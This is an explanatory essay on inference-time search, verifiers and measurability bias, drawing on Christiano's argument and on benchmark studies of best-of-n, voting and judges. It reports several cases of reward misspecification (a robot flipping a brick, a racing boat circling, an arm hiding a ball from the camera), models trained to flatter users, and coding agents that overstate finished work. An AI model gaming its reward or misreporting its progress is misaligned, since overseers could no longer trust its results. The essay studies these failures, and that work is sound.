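# Inference-time search, verifiers and the pull towards checkable objectives

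## Measurable goals, prompted goals and compute spent at inference

A large language model produces text by predicting each piece from everything before it. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model by typing prompts and reading its answers, a stage called inference. Inference used to take relatively little computation, with one answer per prompt. Now a model may generate a thousand answers to a single question, or write pages of reasoning before it settles on a line of code. The computation a trained model uses while answering is called test-time compute.

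The largest documented gains from test-time compute come on tasks where right answers are easy to tell from wrong ones. Proof-checking software can verify a formal mathematical proof, and a set of tests can check a computer program, though less reliably. Nobody has an equivalent for deciding whether a policy memo gives wise advice. This difference is relevant to an older worry in AI safety, that strong optimisation will advance measurable goals and leave the rest behind. Goals written in plain language seemed to ease that worry, but it is an open question whether heavy search at inference brings it back.

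### Getting what we can measure

People often use a measurement, called a proxy, in place of the goal they care about. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the examples of test scores for education and step counts for health. Most proxies do little harm as long as nobody optimizes for them very hard.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) argues that machine learning pushes very hard towards goals that are easy to measure. If someone wants Bob to vote for Alice, they can try many persuasion strategies and see which ones work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for the action that gets his vote. Either technique works for any goal that is easy to measure over a short time. But if they want to help Bob figure out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, they can't rely on trial and error, because they can't quickly check whether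 an attempt was good. They have to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well.

Measurable goals are already easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Christiano argues that machine learning widens this gap because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and search large spaces of possible actions. He predicts that people will use this power by building proxies for what they care about, and that the proxies will diverge from those goals. For example, a police force that optimises for few complaints and a reported sense of security ends up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. People can fix each proxy as it fails for a while, but eventually the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning. Finding them then requires trial and error, which must itself be optimised for something measurable.

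Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, restated the argument as holding if nobody has found a satisfactory way to make AI systems try to do what people intend. Clarke also asked why people would not simply stop. One answer is competition. For example, a police chief who sees that a crime-prediction program is biased may keep it anyway, because the department is held responsible for its reported crime rate and has no budget for more staff. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that it is not obvious whether people would, on reflection, choose lower crime with algorithmic bias or higher crime with only human bias. More generally, it is hard to show that a proxy has displaced the real goal, because doing so requires some independent way to judge progress on the real goal, which is itself hard to measure.

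The forum post *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, written at the end of the 2010s, raised three objections to Christiano but presented none as decisive. One was that people over-apply a new tool, then notice where it fails and stop. Its historical example was George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best solution to a large class of numerical problems, and decided to let an IBM computer choose his diet with it. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods and got 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he settled for common sense. The best reply in the comments was that Dantzig could check each diet before anyone ate it, whereas the systems in Christiano's story act with some autonomy and make subtler mistakes. Another commenter thought that the story applies only once AI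 runs most of the economy, perhaps 90% of it, which has no precedent.

The post also objected that evidence was missing. Companies had already deployed a great deal of machine learning, so a gradual failure should have been visible somewhere. Commenters gave the example of social media feeds that maximise clicks, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who holds that such feeds make users more extreme because extreme users are more predictable. That evidence was thin, because the comment citing Russell also reported Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, as saying that the company had changed its system some time before.

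The remaining objection is more serious. Machine learning of that period had many weaknesses, so it was unclear why measurement should be singled out. For instance, it also needed vast datasets, and a country's GDP is easy to measure but yields at most a few hundred data points. One commenter replied that deep learning would probably overcome its other limits. The commenter thought models would probably also learn to do what people mean instead of what people measure, but considered this the predicted improvement most likely to fail. The case for prompted goals is that models have since largely learned to do what people mean.

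### How training on a reward goes wrong

A machine acquires a goal in training through an objective function, a formula the designer writes to turn behaviour into a number. In reinforcement learning the number is a reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the system's weights to make behaviour that preceded a high reward more likely. The formula is the only part of this process that carries the designer's intention. *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the formula is only a simplified proxy for what the designer wants. Animals also exploit gaps between what is rewarded and what is wanted. A captive dolphin in Mississippi, which earned fish by bringing trash to its handler, hoarded the trash and tore off small pieces to hand in one by one.

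*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) collects the standard cases of reward misspecification in machines. Researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack red Legos on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the reward came from hitting targets along the course, so the trained boat circled a lagoon and kept hitting the same targets without finishing the race. The problem also occurs when the reward comes from human judges. A system trained on people's approval to grasp a ball instead learned to hover its arm between the ball and the camera.

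An agent trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. In a world with few chests and many keys, the agent kept collecting keys because keys and reward had gone together throughout training.

CSET also observes that many of the tasks on which machine learning had advanced most over the preceding decade had good-enough proxies readily available. Training therefore favoured measurable goals well before anyone searched at inference.

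### Goals in plain language

A prompted goal is one that someone gives a trained model as a written instruction, rather than through a reward during training. Language agents, which run on such goals, wrap a language model in ordinary software that stores English sentences to serve as beliefs, goals and plans. The software calls the model repeatedly to summarize events, select relevant memories and draft the next plan. In Smallville, a simulated town of language agents, one resident started the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it canvassing, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

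Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who are philosophers, argue that this design changes the problem. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A system that learns from a reward gets its goal only through a mathematical function, and designers struggle to write a function that captures the goal.
2. A language agent gets its goal as a sentence, for example an instruction to organise a Valentine's Day party. Nobody has to find a formula.
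3. The language model inside the agent has enough common sense to read the sentence as people mean it. An agent with the instruction to put red Legos on blue ones will not flip the red ones over, and an agent with the instruction to win the race has no reason to circle the lagoon.
4. The same common sense keeps means apart from ends. An agent whose goal is to open chests will gather only as many keys as the chests require.
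5. The goal and the plan sit in memory as readable text, so an overseer can inspect them.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents bypass reward misspecification and largely avoid goal misgeneralisation. To illustrate how much this might matter, they start from an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, which implies roughly a 10% chance of catastrophe through loss of control if human-level AI arrives. The figure drops to 0.05% on a generous reading of their argument and to 1.9% on a modest one. The wide gap between these figures suggests that the argument leaves the size of the risk very uncertain. The argument also covers only humans losing control of a system, not humans misusing one, as Kirk-Giannini stressed in a later reply to a critic.

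When the two philosophers posted the paper on a forum, readers challenged several of its steps. One objected to the fifth, arguing that English words in a file need not mean what they appear to mean, because the surrounding software could store every task as its opposite and reverse it before acting. The philosophers replied that one can always recover the right translation by studying the software. That is true of the software, but the model that reads the sentences is a neural network, and the philosophers grant that its inner workings remain opaque.

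A more damaging objection was that language agents will not stay as the paper describes them. To make them powerful, developers will train the underlying model by reinforcement learning on tasks, which brings back the old problems with reward. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that they had already discussed similar concerns, and asked how a model that answers one prompt at a time and then forgets it could form a plan to steer an agent. Their critic thought the model could easily guess its situation from the prompt. But the objection doesn't depend on a hidden plan, because a model that is trying to follow its instruction can still have habits it learned from a reward. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's list of misspecified rewards includes language models that learned from human approval to tell users what they seemed to want to hear. The model at the centre of a language agent has typically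 been trained in a similar way.

The third step, about common sense, has held up better. Models have improved a great deal at following instructions since 2023, though the evidence is skewed towards instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. IFEval, a standard benchmark, consists of these. Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, built a harder variant and ran 46 models on it. Performance fell by up to 61.8% under subtle changes to the prompts. That is the worst case, but it suggests that near-perfect scores on the original, such as the 95.9% that an earlier version of the paper reports for GPT-5, overstate how dependably models follow instructions. Mehta, Panavas and Chen (2026) argue in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* that program-checked benchmarks cover narrow, surface-level constraints, while instructions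 in real work are hard to check with a script. They work at Surge AI, which sells expert-written data for such purposes, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but it is hard to dispute.

A written instruction makes a goal less dependent on any metric. The person setting the goal no longer needs a formula for it, and crude failures like the Lego one become much less likely. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that language agents may do worse than reward-trained ones on tasks that require know-how or experimentation, and that this would draw investment back to reinforcement learning. They propose adding modules that learn from rewards on narrow tasks.

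### Three ways to spend compute on an answer

Most uses of test-time compute need a verifier, which is anything that judges a candidate answer. A verifier can be a proof checker, a test suite, a model trained to give scores, or another language model prompted to grade. An automatic checker is a verifier that is a program with fixed rules, such as a proof checker or test suite.

The simplest method is to sample many answers to the same prompt, with some randomness so that they differ, and then select one. The selection rule may be a majority vote, or it may be best-of-n, in which a verifier rates every answer and keeps the best. Sampling can greatly improve results on code and mathematics if a reliable checker selects the answer.

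In steered search, the verifier scores partial answers, perhaps after each step of a solution. The search program drops those with low scores and spends the remaining computation on the rest, so the verifier influences which answers the model finishes.

In long reasoning, the model writes an extended chain of intermediate steps before its answer, trying approaches and going back over its own work. This needs no outside verifier at inference, but developers usually use one in training. They teach models to reason at length through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model when an automatic check accepts its final answer. According to the forum post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, RLVR is also the usual explanation for why current models do better on easy-to-verify tasks than on hard-to-verify ones. Training favours tasks on which good and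 bad outputs are easy to tell apart, a tendency also called "verifier's law". The post also cautions that a task may look unverifiable today partly because of what current models are good at.

When a model gives a single answer, the prompted goal guides it directly. When these methods produce a hundred answers, something has to rank them, and a goal such as "write a fair summary of this dispute" can't be used for ranking until a verifier turns it into a verdict. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose similar checks for safety. They suggest that GPT-4 could grade each plan for effectiveness and danger, with the agent blocked if a plan fails, or that ten copies of the model might all have to recommend a plan before the agent acts on it. Blocking bad plans puts far less pressure on a verifier than searching for the plan with the highest grade, but both place a score between the written goal and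 the action.

Christiano's argument fits this arrangement surprisingly well for a text from 2019. A commenter, Tobias Baumann, objected that a generally intelligent system should also be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals. Christiano agreed that AI need not be biased towards the measurable. His claim was about two kinds of technology, those that try many things and do more of what works, and those that consider many things and do the one they predict will work. Training on a reward is the first kind. Best-of-n is very nearly the second, however plainly someone words the goal.

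### Unequal gains and goal substitution

Measurability bias is the tendency of an optimising process to make more progress on goals that are easy to measure than on goals that are hard to measure. The term covers two things that need different evidence.

Suppose an agent's owner asks it to speed up an accounting program and make it easier for the next engineer to maintain. Speed is easy to measure with a clock, but maintainability is hard to check because no program can judge it and experienced engineers disagree about it. The owner then gives the agent a hundred times the test-time compute. The program might end up ten times faster but just as maintainable as it would have been without the extra compute. This is an example of unequal gains, in which extra compute improves checkable tasks more than hard-to-check ones. Alternatively, the agent might speed up the program by tangling the code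 until nobody can follow it, and do this more the longer it searches. This is goal substitution, in which a system pursues a checkable stand-in at the expense of the goal it was given.

To show unequal gains, an experimenter would hold the model fixed, raise the inference compute, and compare the improvement on checkable and hard-to-check tasks of similar starting difficulty. Scoring the hard-to-check tasks takes many careful human judgements. When experts disagree, their scores are noisy and can hide a real improvement, so a flat result on these tasks is weaker evidence of no gain than it looks.

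Detecting goal substitution requires two measurements from the same runs: the score that guided the search, and an independent judgement of how well the agent did what the instruction asked. A score that keeps rising with compute while the independent judgement falls is evidence of substitution. Comparing the agent with a version that searches only lightly helps to separate substitution from misunderstanding, since an agent that misunderstands its instruction would fail without any search. Single cases, such as a coding agent that overstates what it has finished, can suggest substitution but seldom show whether search was the cause.

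Unequal gains can occur without goal substitution because they concern rates of improvement. In the first version of the accounting story, the agent served both halves of its instruction and nothing got worse, but compute helped with only one half. Christiano's argument begins with unequal gains, when machine learning widens the gap between the two kinds of goal, and reaches substitution only after people respond by building proxies and handing them to powerful systems. An agent can also substitute a proxy by itself if its internal search needs a score and the nearest available one is poor. Dantzig's experience is more reassuring about unequal gains than about substitution. A user who pays for more compute and gets the same mediocre memo can see that nothing improved, but a user whose agent has substituted goals sees a rising score.

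## Drawing many answers and choosing one

Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one that a verifier scores highest. It is the simplest way to turn extra computation into a better answer. The n answers don't depend on each other, so they can all be generated at once.

For this to work, the model has to produce a correct answer at least once and the verifier has to pick it out. Suppose a model solves some problem with probability p on each attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of getting at least one correct answer is therefore

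1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a single attempt is correct with probability p = 0.02, a hundred attempts include at least one correct answer with probability of about 0.87. The latter probability is the problem's coverage. For a set of problems, coverage is the share on which at least one drawn answer is correct. Researchers also report it as pass@k, where k is the number of draws.

The user receives only one answer, so coverage is an upper limit on the success rate. The chance of delivering a correct answer equals the coverage multiplied by the chance that selection picks a correct answer when there is one. With a perfect verifier, the success rate in this example is the full 0.87. If the program picks one of the hundred answers at random, the success rate is 0.02, the same as asking once. Drawing more answers therefore helps only if selection is better than random.

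Majority voting needs no verifier. The program extracts the final answer from each attempt and returns the most common one. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) prefer the name "plurality voting" in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, since the winner may have far less than half of the votes. The method fails on the example above if the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the correct one. If a wrong answer comes up 30% of the time, a hundred attempts contain about 30 copies of it and 2 of the correct answer, and a thousand attempts contain about 300 and 20. The vote is then almost certain to be wrong, whereas a single attempt has a 2% chance of being correct.

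Voting also requires answers that a program can match. It can compare the final numbers from two attempts at an arithmetic problem, but a hundred essays will all be different.

### The 2024 experiments

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the founding study of this trade-off, let models attempt each problem in four problem sets up to 10,000 times. GSM8K contains school arithmetic word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems. MiniF2F-MATH states mathematical problems in Lean, a formal language whose proof checker can verify a solution. CodeContests contains competitive programming tasks with test cases. The study also allowed 250 attempts per problem on a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite. Each problem in this set is a real bug report or request from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model must edit the project's code so that its unit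 tests pass.

Measuring coverage directly would be noisy, because a single batch of k answers may be lucky or unlucky. Brown and colleagues instead drew a larger number N of answers to each problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k that contain no correct answer. For example, if 2 of 10 answers are correct, then 56 of the 120 possible batches of three contain neither, so pass@3 is about 0.53. Averaging over problems gives the coverage of the whole set.

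Coverage rose with the number of attempts on all five sets. On SWE-bench Lite, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which used a mixture of two much stronger models, solved 43% with one attempt. Repeated sampling could also be cheap. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same software solved 26.7% for $51.

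The 56% is a coverage figure, meaning that Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the 250 attempts passed the unit tests the benchmark uses for grading. A developer with a new bug would usually have to write such tests before a program could pick out a successful attempt. The tests were also imperfect. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the same solution could pass on one run and fail on another. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems with known Python solutions had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct. Tests can also accept wrong programs, and these false positives become more likely as the number of attempts grows.

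Small models showed some of the steepest gains. Pythia-160M went from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Luck could explain this, since a model that guesses numbers will eventually guess the right one. Brown and colleagues checked for this by reading 105 solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had reached correct answers on GSM8K, and the reasoning was valid in more than 90% of them. But the check covered neither MATH nor the Pythia models, so guessing may explain more of the coverage there. Sampling didn't help the Pythia models on CodeContests, where they all scored zero after 10,000 attempts per problem. If p is zero or nearly so, no practical number of attempts will change the result.

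Across a whole benchmark, coverage climbs much more slowly than the formula for a single problem suggests. Brown and colleagues found that it often rose by a similar amount each time they multiplied the number of attempts by the same factor. This happens because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves half of the problems with probability 0.04 per attempt and can never solve the others. Its average success rate is 0.02, as in the earlier example, but its coverage after a hundred attempts is only about 0.49, compared with 0.87 in that example. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that if the average success rate is s, coverage after n attempts is at most 1 − (1 − s)^n, with equality only if every problem is equally hard.

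They also derive the slow climb by assuming that difficulty follows a beta distribution, a standard family of bell-like or U-shaped curves. The share of unsolved problems then eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−α), where n is the number of attempts and a small α means that many problems are very hard for the model. Even with a perfect verifier, halving the unsolved share requires multiplying the number of attempts by 2^(1/α), which is four when α = 0.5 and sixteen when α = 0.25.

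### Why voting stops improving

GSM8K and MATH have answer keys, but a system in use has none, so it needs another way to choose among its answers. Brown and colleagues tried three common methods: majority voting, best-of-n with a reward model (a model trained to predict how good an answer is), and a vote in which each answer counted in proportion to its reward-model score.

All three methods improved little as the number of attempts grew. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of the three methods was less than one percentage point, from 40.50% to 41.41%. So at 10,000 attempts, on more than half of the problems, the model had generated a correct answer but the method selected a wrong one.

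For voting, Bay and Yearick give a short proof of why this happens. As the number of attempts grows, the frequency of each answer approaches the probability that the model gives it, so the model's most common answer becomes almost certain to win. The vote then succeeds or fails depending on whether that answer is correct. Accuracy on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of problems where the most common answer is correct, a limit Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling, after the statistical mode. On problems where the model favours a wrong answer but can produce the right one, extra attempts raise coverage and lower the accuracy of the vote.

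Bay and Yearick then measured the gap in published sets of answers. In the GSM8K answers that Brown and colleagues had released for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage was almost 100%, but voting accuracy levelled off at 87%. On MATH-500, a subset of 500 MATH problems, they analysed 256 answers per problem from a model with only about a billion weights. Coverage reached 88%, but voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. The answers to one problem were typically concentrated on the equivalent of about thirteen different values. They also checked whether attempts made in the same session resembled each other and so added little information. They found almost no such dependence, and voting was instead limited by the model's preference for particular answers.

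Voting still helps at small scale. The same small model got about 27% of MATH-500 right with a single attempt, and voting added about 18 points before the gains stopped. Voting can find the correct answer even when most of the model's attempts are wrong. The model was right in over half of its attempts on only 20% of the problems, yet voting solved about 45%, because the wrong attempts were often scattered over many values and the correct answer was still the most common one.

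The proof doesn't apply to best-of-n with a trained scorer, because a scorer can give its highest score to an answer that appears only once. Bay and Yearick note that the limit of best-of-n depends on how well the scorer ranks answers. The stall that Brown and colleagues saw is therefore evidence about their reward model, which dates from 2024 and has 8 billion weights, and better scorers might do better. Accuracy could also fall as more answers are drawn, because a flawed scorer has more chances to overrate a bad one, a problem known as overoptimisation.

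### What a selector has to know

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, separate coverage from what they call identifiability, which is whether the available evidence distinguishes a correct answer from an incorrect one. They use a simple example to prove that coverage doesn't guarantee identifiability. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred possible answers equally often, and all but one are correct. The model behaves the same way whichever answer is wrong, so even a million draws give no information about which one to avoid. A random pick would be correct 99% of the time, but a selector choosing between a correct answer and the wrong one, with no other information, can't reliably do better than chance. It needs information from another source, such as running the code, checking a proof or asking a judge with relevant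 knowledge.

Each comparison can be only weakly informative, because repeating it reduces the error. Suppose a language model judge compares a correct answer with an incorrect one and picks the correct one with probability ½ + σ. If the system repeats the comparison r times and takes the majority, the chance of choosing the wrong answer is at most e^(−2rσ²). For a judge that is right 60% of the time, σ is 0.1, and about 230 comparisons guarantee an error rate of at most 1% on that pair. A judge that is right 75% of the time needs about 37.

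This guarantee rests on two strong assumptions. The judge must be better than chance on every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, and its repeated verdicts on a pair must be independent. A real judge may prefer a particular wrong answer because it sounds confident or uses a familiar method. On that pair the judge is right less than half the time, and asking it more times makes the wrong choice more likely. Majority voting is limited in the same way, except that the bias is in the model that writes the answers.

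The method worked surprisingly well in practice. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems similar to those in SWE-bench Lite. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the problems, and at least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0%. Their selector asked a model to reject poor candidates and then compared the remaining ones in pairs, without access to the hidden tests that determine the score. It reached 76.4%, which closed 78% of the gap between the single-attempt score and the limit set by coverage.

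On 89% of the problems that the system still failed, none of the eight attempts was correct, so no selector could have picked a right answer. Doubling the attempts to sixteen raised coverage only from 79.0% to 79.2%. Comparing each pair three times instead of once raised the score only from 75.5% to 76.2%. That would fit a judge that repeats its mistakes, although the score was also already close to the limit set by coverage.

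In another experiment, Sunkaraneni and colleagues took a fixed set of attempts from a different model, Qwen3.6-27B, and changed only what the judge could see. With access to the rest of the code repository, the judge's measured advantage over chance rose from 4 to 9 percentage points, and the share of problems solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%. The gain must have come from the better information, but it was modest, leaving the share solved well below this set's coverage of 79.2%.

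A judge's usefulness can also depend on whether it scores answers separately or compares them in pairs. On GSM-Plus, a variant of the school arithmetic set, separate scoring worked less well as the number of answers grew, because more of them tied for the top score. With eight answers, the top score was tied 93% of the time. Pairwise comparison kept recovering between 77% and 80% of the available gain. The study also found cases in which a simple rule beat the judge, and others in which the judge's choices were worse than no selection.

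### Right answers without an automatic checker

Many questions have a definite right answer that no program can confirm when the model responds. For example, an examiner has the answer to a graduate physics question, but a user who asks it does not. Brown and colleagues' results on MATH suggested that drawing more samples would quickly stop helping on such questions. Methods for choosing among the sampled answers have improved a great deal since then.

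Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combine many mediocre verifiers into one good one. Their system, Weaver, uses 33 verifiers, a mix of reward models and language models prompted to act as judges. Averaging the scores works poorly because the verifiers vary widely in quality. An average of ten highly ranked reward models did worse than majority voting. The better verifiers should count for more, but identifying them would normally take thousands of answers already marked as right or wrong.

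Weaver estimates the quality of each verifier mostly from how often the verifiers agree. It first converts every score into a verdict of accept or reject and drops the least useful verifiers. It then assumes that verifiers make their mistakes independently, once the true status of the answer is fixed. Under that assumption, the chance that two verifiers both accept an answer is

P(both accept) = P(right) · a₁ · a₂ + P(wrong) · b₁ · b₂,

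where a₁ and a₂ are the rates at which each accepts right answers, and b₁ and b₂ the rates at which each accepts wrong ones. Weaver can count how often both accept without knowing which answers are right. It estimates P(right) from a small marked sample, about 1% of the questions. The acceptance rates are unknown, but every pair of verifiers gives another equation. Thirty-three verifiers make 528 pairs and have only 66 unknown rates, so an optimiser can look for the rates that fit all the equations best. Weaver uses those rates to calculate how likely each answer is to be right, and delivers the likeliest.

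Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model not trained in long reasoning. The questions came from MATH-500, the graduate science set GPQA Diamond, and two collections of exam questions from many subjects. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
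| One attempt | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Majority vote over 100 | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Weaver over 100 | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| Coverage at 100 | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |

Weaver captured most of the gain that coverage made possible, while voting captured a small part. Weaver's average score was about level with that of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that scored 86.7% with one attempt. The largest improvement came on GPQA Diamond, where voting had also fallen furthest short of coverage.

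There are reasons to read these figures cautiously. All but one of the sets are multiple-choice, so coverage partly reflects guesses that eventually hit the right option. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because Saad-Falcon and colleagues report diminishing returns from extra verifiers, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions. They also explored fitting separate weights for questions of different difficulty, but they measured difficulty by how many of the model's answers were correct, which a user without an answer key wouldn't know. Weaver had trouble with the hardest mathematics they tried, from the AIMO competition, because so few of the answers were correct.

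Running dozens of large verifiers on a hundred answers also takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model to reproduce Weaver's combined score. The small model kept about 98% of the accuracy and, by their account, cut the computation spent on verification by up to 99.97%. They trained and tested it on questions from the same sets, so it may be less accurate on new kinds of question.

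Another approach uses the model's own confidence instead of a verifier. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Confidence is high when most of the probability falls on one token. Choosing the answer with the highest average confidence takes almost no extra computation and, unlike voting, works on computer programs and other free-form text.

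Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, found that this simple rule often lowers accuracy. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it reduced the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, from 76.5% for a single attempt to 68.0%. The trouble came from hard problems. On programming tasks that GPT-OSS-120B solved less than a fifth of the time, the model was on average slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Kong and colleagues suggest that a model which is confident from the start has often settled on one approach too early. Their alternative score takes the model's confidence near the end of its reasoning and subtracts three times its confidence near the beginning, which favours answers where the model started uncertain and became confident.

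The gains are small. With 64 answers to choose from, the best version of the method raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 65.7% to 69.7%. A version that used the whole output instead of only the reasoning lowered the score to 62.2%. On the hardest third of the problems, the method reached 17.2%, compared with 13.4% for plain confidence. A model's confidence seems to give some information about whether its answer is correct, but much less than an outside verifier can.

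Weaver and the paired comparisons are strong evidence that search also helps where no program can check the result. On tasks with a right answer, a good enough judge can capture much of the improvement available from sampling many answers. On this evidence, unequal gains are likely on a narrower range of tasks. But these tasks still have answer keys, which let researchers measure the improvement, tune the method and discard selectors that make results worse. The keys may also explain why the verifiers work well, since reward models usually learn from human ratings or known correct answers, and mathematics has plenty of known answers. Building a judge for policy memos, which have no answer key, is a different problem.

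### Tests, votes and a model judge compared

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) make one of the few comparisons across several kinds of task that also include the cost of selection. Their benchmark, SELF-POT, was released in October 2026 and has 350 tasks in mathematics, programming, office-style workflows and command-line work. They ran five inexpensive reasoning models on it and compared them with a single attempt by Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger and more expensive model.

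On the programming tasks, each model wrote three candidate programs and then judged which was best. Five models and 100 tasks gave 500 cases. The judge's choice was correct in 376 of them, fewer than the 419 that the models got right with a single attempt. Yang and colleagues then applied a much simpler rule to the same candidates. Each task comes with a few public examples of inputs and correct outputs, and the rule picked the program that passed the most of them. This gave 453 correct submissions and cut the cost by 12% to 49%, because no judge was needed. At least one of the three programs was correct in 457 cases, so the rule failed to pick a correct program in only four of those.

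Most of the difference between the automatic checks and the model judge came from cases where the judge failed to return a usable choice, for example because it never named a valid candidate. Yang and colleagues counted those cases as wrong. When they submitted the first non-empty program instead, the judge's total rose from 376 to 437. Poor handling of a missing answer therefore accounted for 61 of the 77 lost cases, and worse choices for the remaining 16. Selection using the examples still did better, but by a much smaller margin, and with this repair the judge's procedure also beat a single attempt.

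The judge also had the public examples and could run the programs on them, so it did not lack information. GLM-5, one of the five models, wrote a correct program for 88 of the 100 tasks but submitted a correct one for only 55. In 27 of the 33 tasks where it had a correct program but did not submit one, its judge had returned no valid choice.

The mathematics tasks had no examples to run. Over 292 sets of three answers, the judge with the same repair was right 186 times and majority voting 182 times. That difference is well within chance, and voting cost between 12% and 21% less. Unlike in programming, some of the losses were misjudgements. Qwen3-Next had a correct answer among its three on 38 of 60 tasks but submitted a correct one on only 30, and every loss came from choosing a wrong answer over a right one. Because each set had only three answers, these results have no bearing on the ceiling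 that voting reaches after dozens of attempts.

Yang and colleagues warn against reading the contrast between programming and mathematics as a large improvement where checks exist and a small one where they don't. Their domains also differ in difficulty, in the feedback available and in how each method had to be set up, so comparing them can't identify which of these caused the difference in gains. Every task in SELF-POT also has an automatic grader behind the scenes, so none is hard to check in the way that a program's maintainability is.

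The costs have also changed since 2024, when several attempts from a cheap model could beat one attempt from an expensive model for less money. On SELF-POT's mathematics tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the best result of the cheap models. With three answers and a judge, it got 52 of 60 right, at a peak price of $0.176 per task. Claude Opus 5.5 got 57 right with one answer per task, at $0.103 each. DeepSeek's off-peak price is about half its peak price, which made it slightly less expensive than Opus, but it was still less accurate. On programming, the DeepSeek model solved 99 of 100 tasks with a single attempt, so choosing among several attempts could barely improve the result.

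### Actions that cannot be undone

Drawing many answers and choosing one works only if the bad ones can be thrown away. Failed attempts at a proof or a program can be, because they have no lasting effect. But an agent that sends emails or changes records in a live system affects the world with every attempt, so it can't complete a task a hundred times and keep only the best result.

Yang and colleagues built this restriction into their agent tasks by letting no method reset the environment or choose between finished runs. Instead, a model drafted several plans and carried out only the one it selected. This didn't help, and on the workflow tasks it lowered the average success rate by more than four percentage points compared with simply attempting the task. But the result is weak evidence against comparing plans, because the procedure often broke down before the model acted. For MiniMax M2.5,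 stages of the procedure failed on 159 of the 160 workflow tasks. Having the agent review its own progress every two steps also hurt performance. With that review, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 55 of the 160 workflows, down from 78.

Coverage isn't defined in this setting because nobody knows whether a rejected plan would have worked. A researcher therefore can't tell a shortage of good plans from a failure to recognise them. The fix used for the programming results doesn't work here either, because an agent halfway through a task can't go back to an earlier attempt once its surroundings have changed.

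In some agent tasks, a system can choose between single actions instead of complete attempts. Kong and colleagues used their confidence score this way in a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. Whenever the agent was about to make a large edit, the system drew 32 candidates and applied only the one with the best score. The share of problems solved rose from 23.0% to 26.9% with GPT-OSS-120B, and from 65.3% to 67.3% with a stronger model. Developers can also have an agent make several complete attempts in a copy of the code or a simulation, then test the results. Without such a copy, a selector has to score each action by its predicted effects, because it can't test them before the agent acts.

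## Automatic tests that pass wrong answers

A proof checker examines every step of a formal proof, so any proof it accepts is valid. A unit test gives a much weaker guarantee because it runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Ten tests may show only that the program works on ten inputs. One standard exercise is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen wrote a function that also dropped everything after the decimal point, turning 2.5 into 2. It passed the tests because their lists contained only whole numbers. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts is called a false positive.

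### A limit that extra attempts cannot raise

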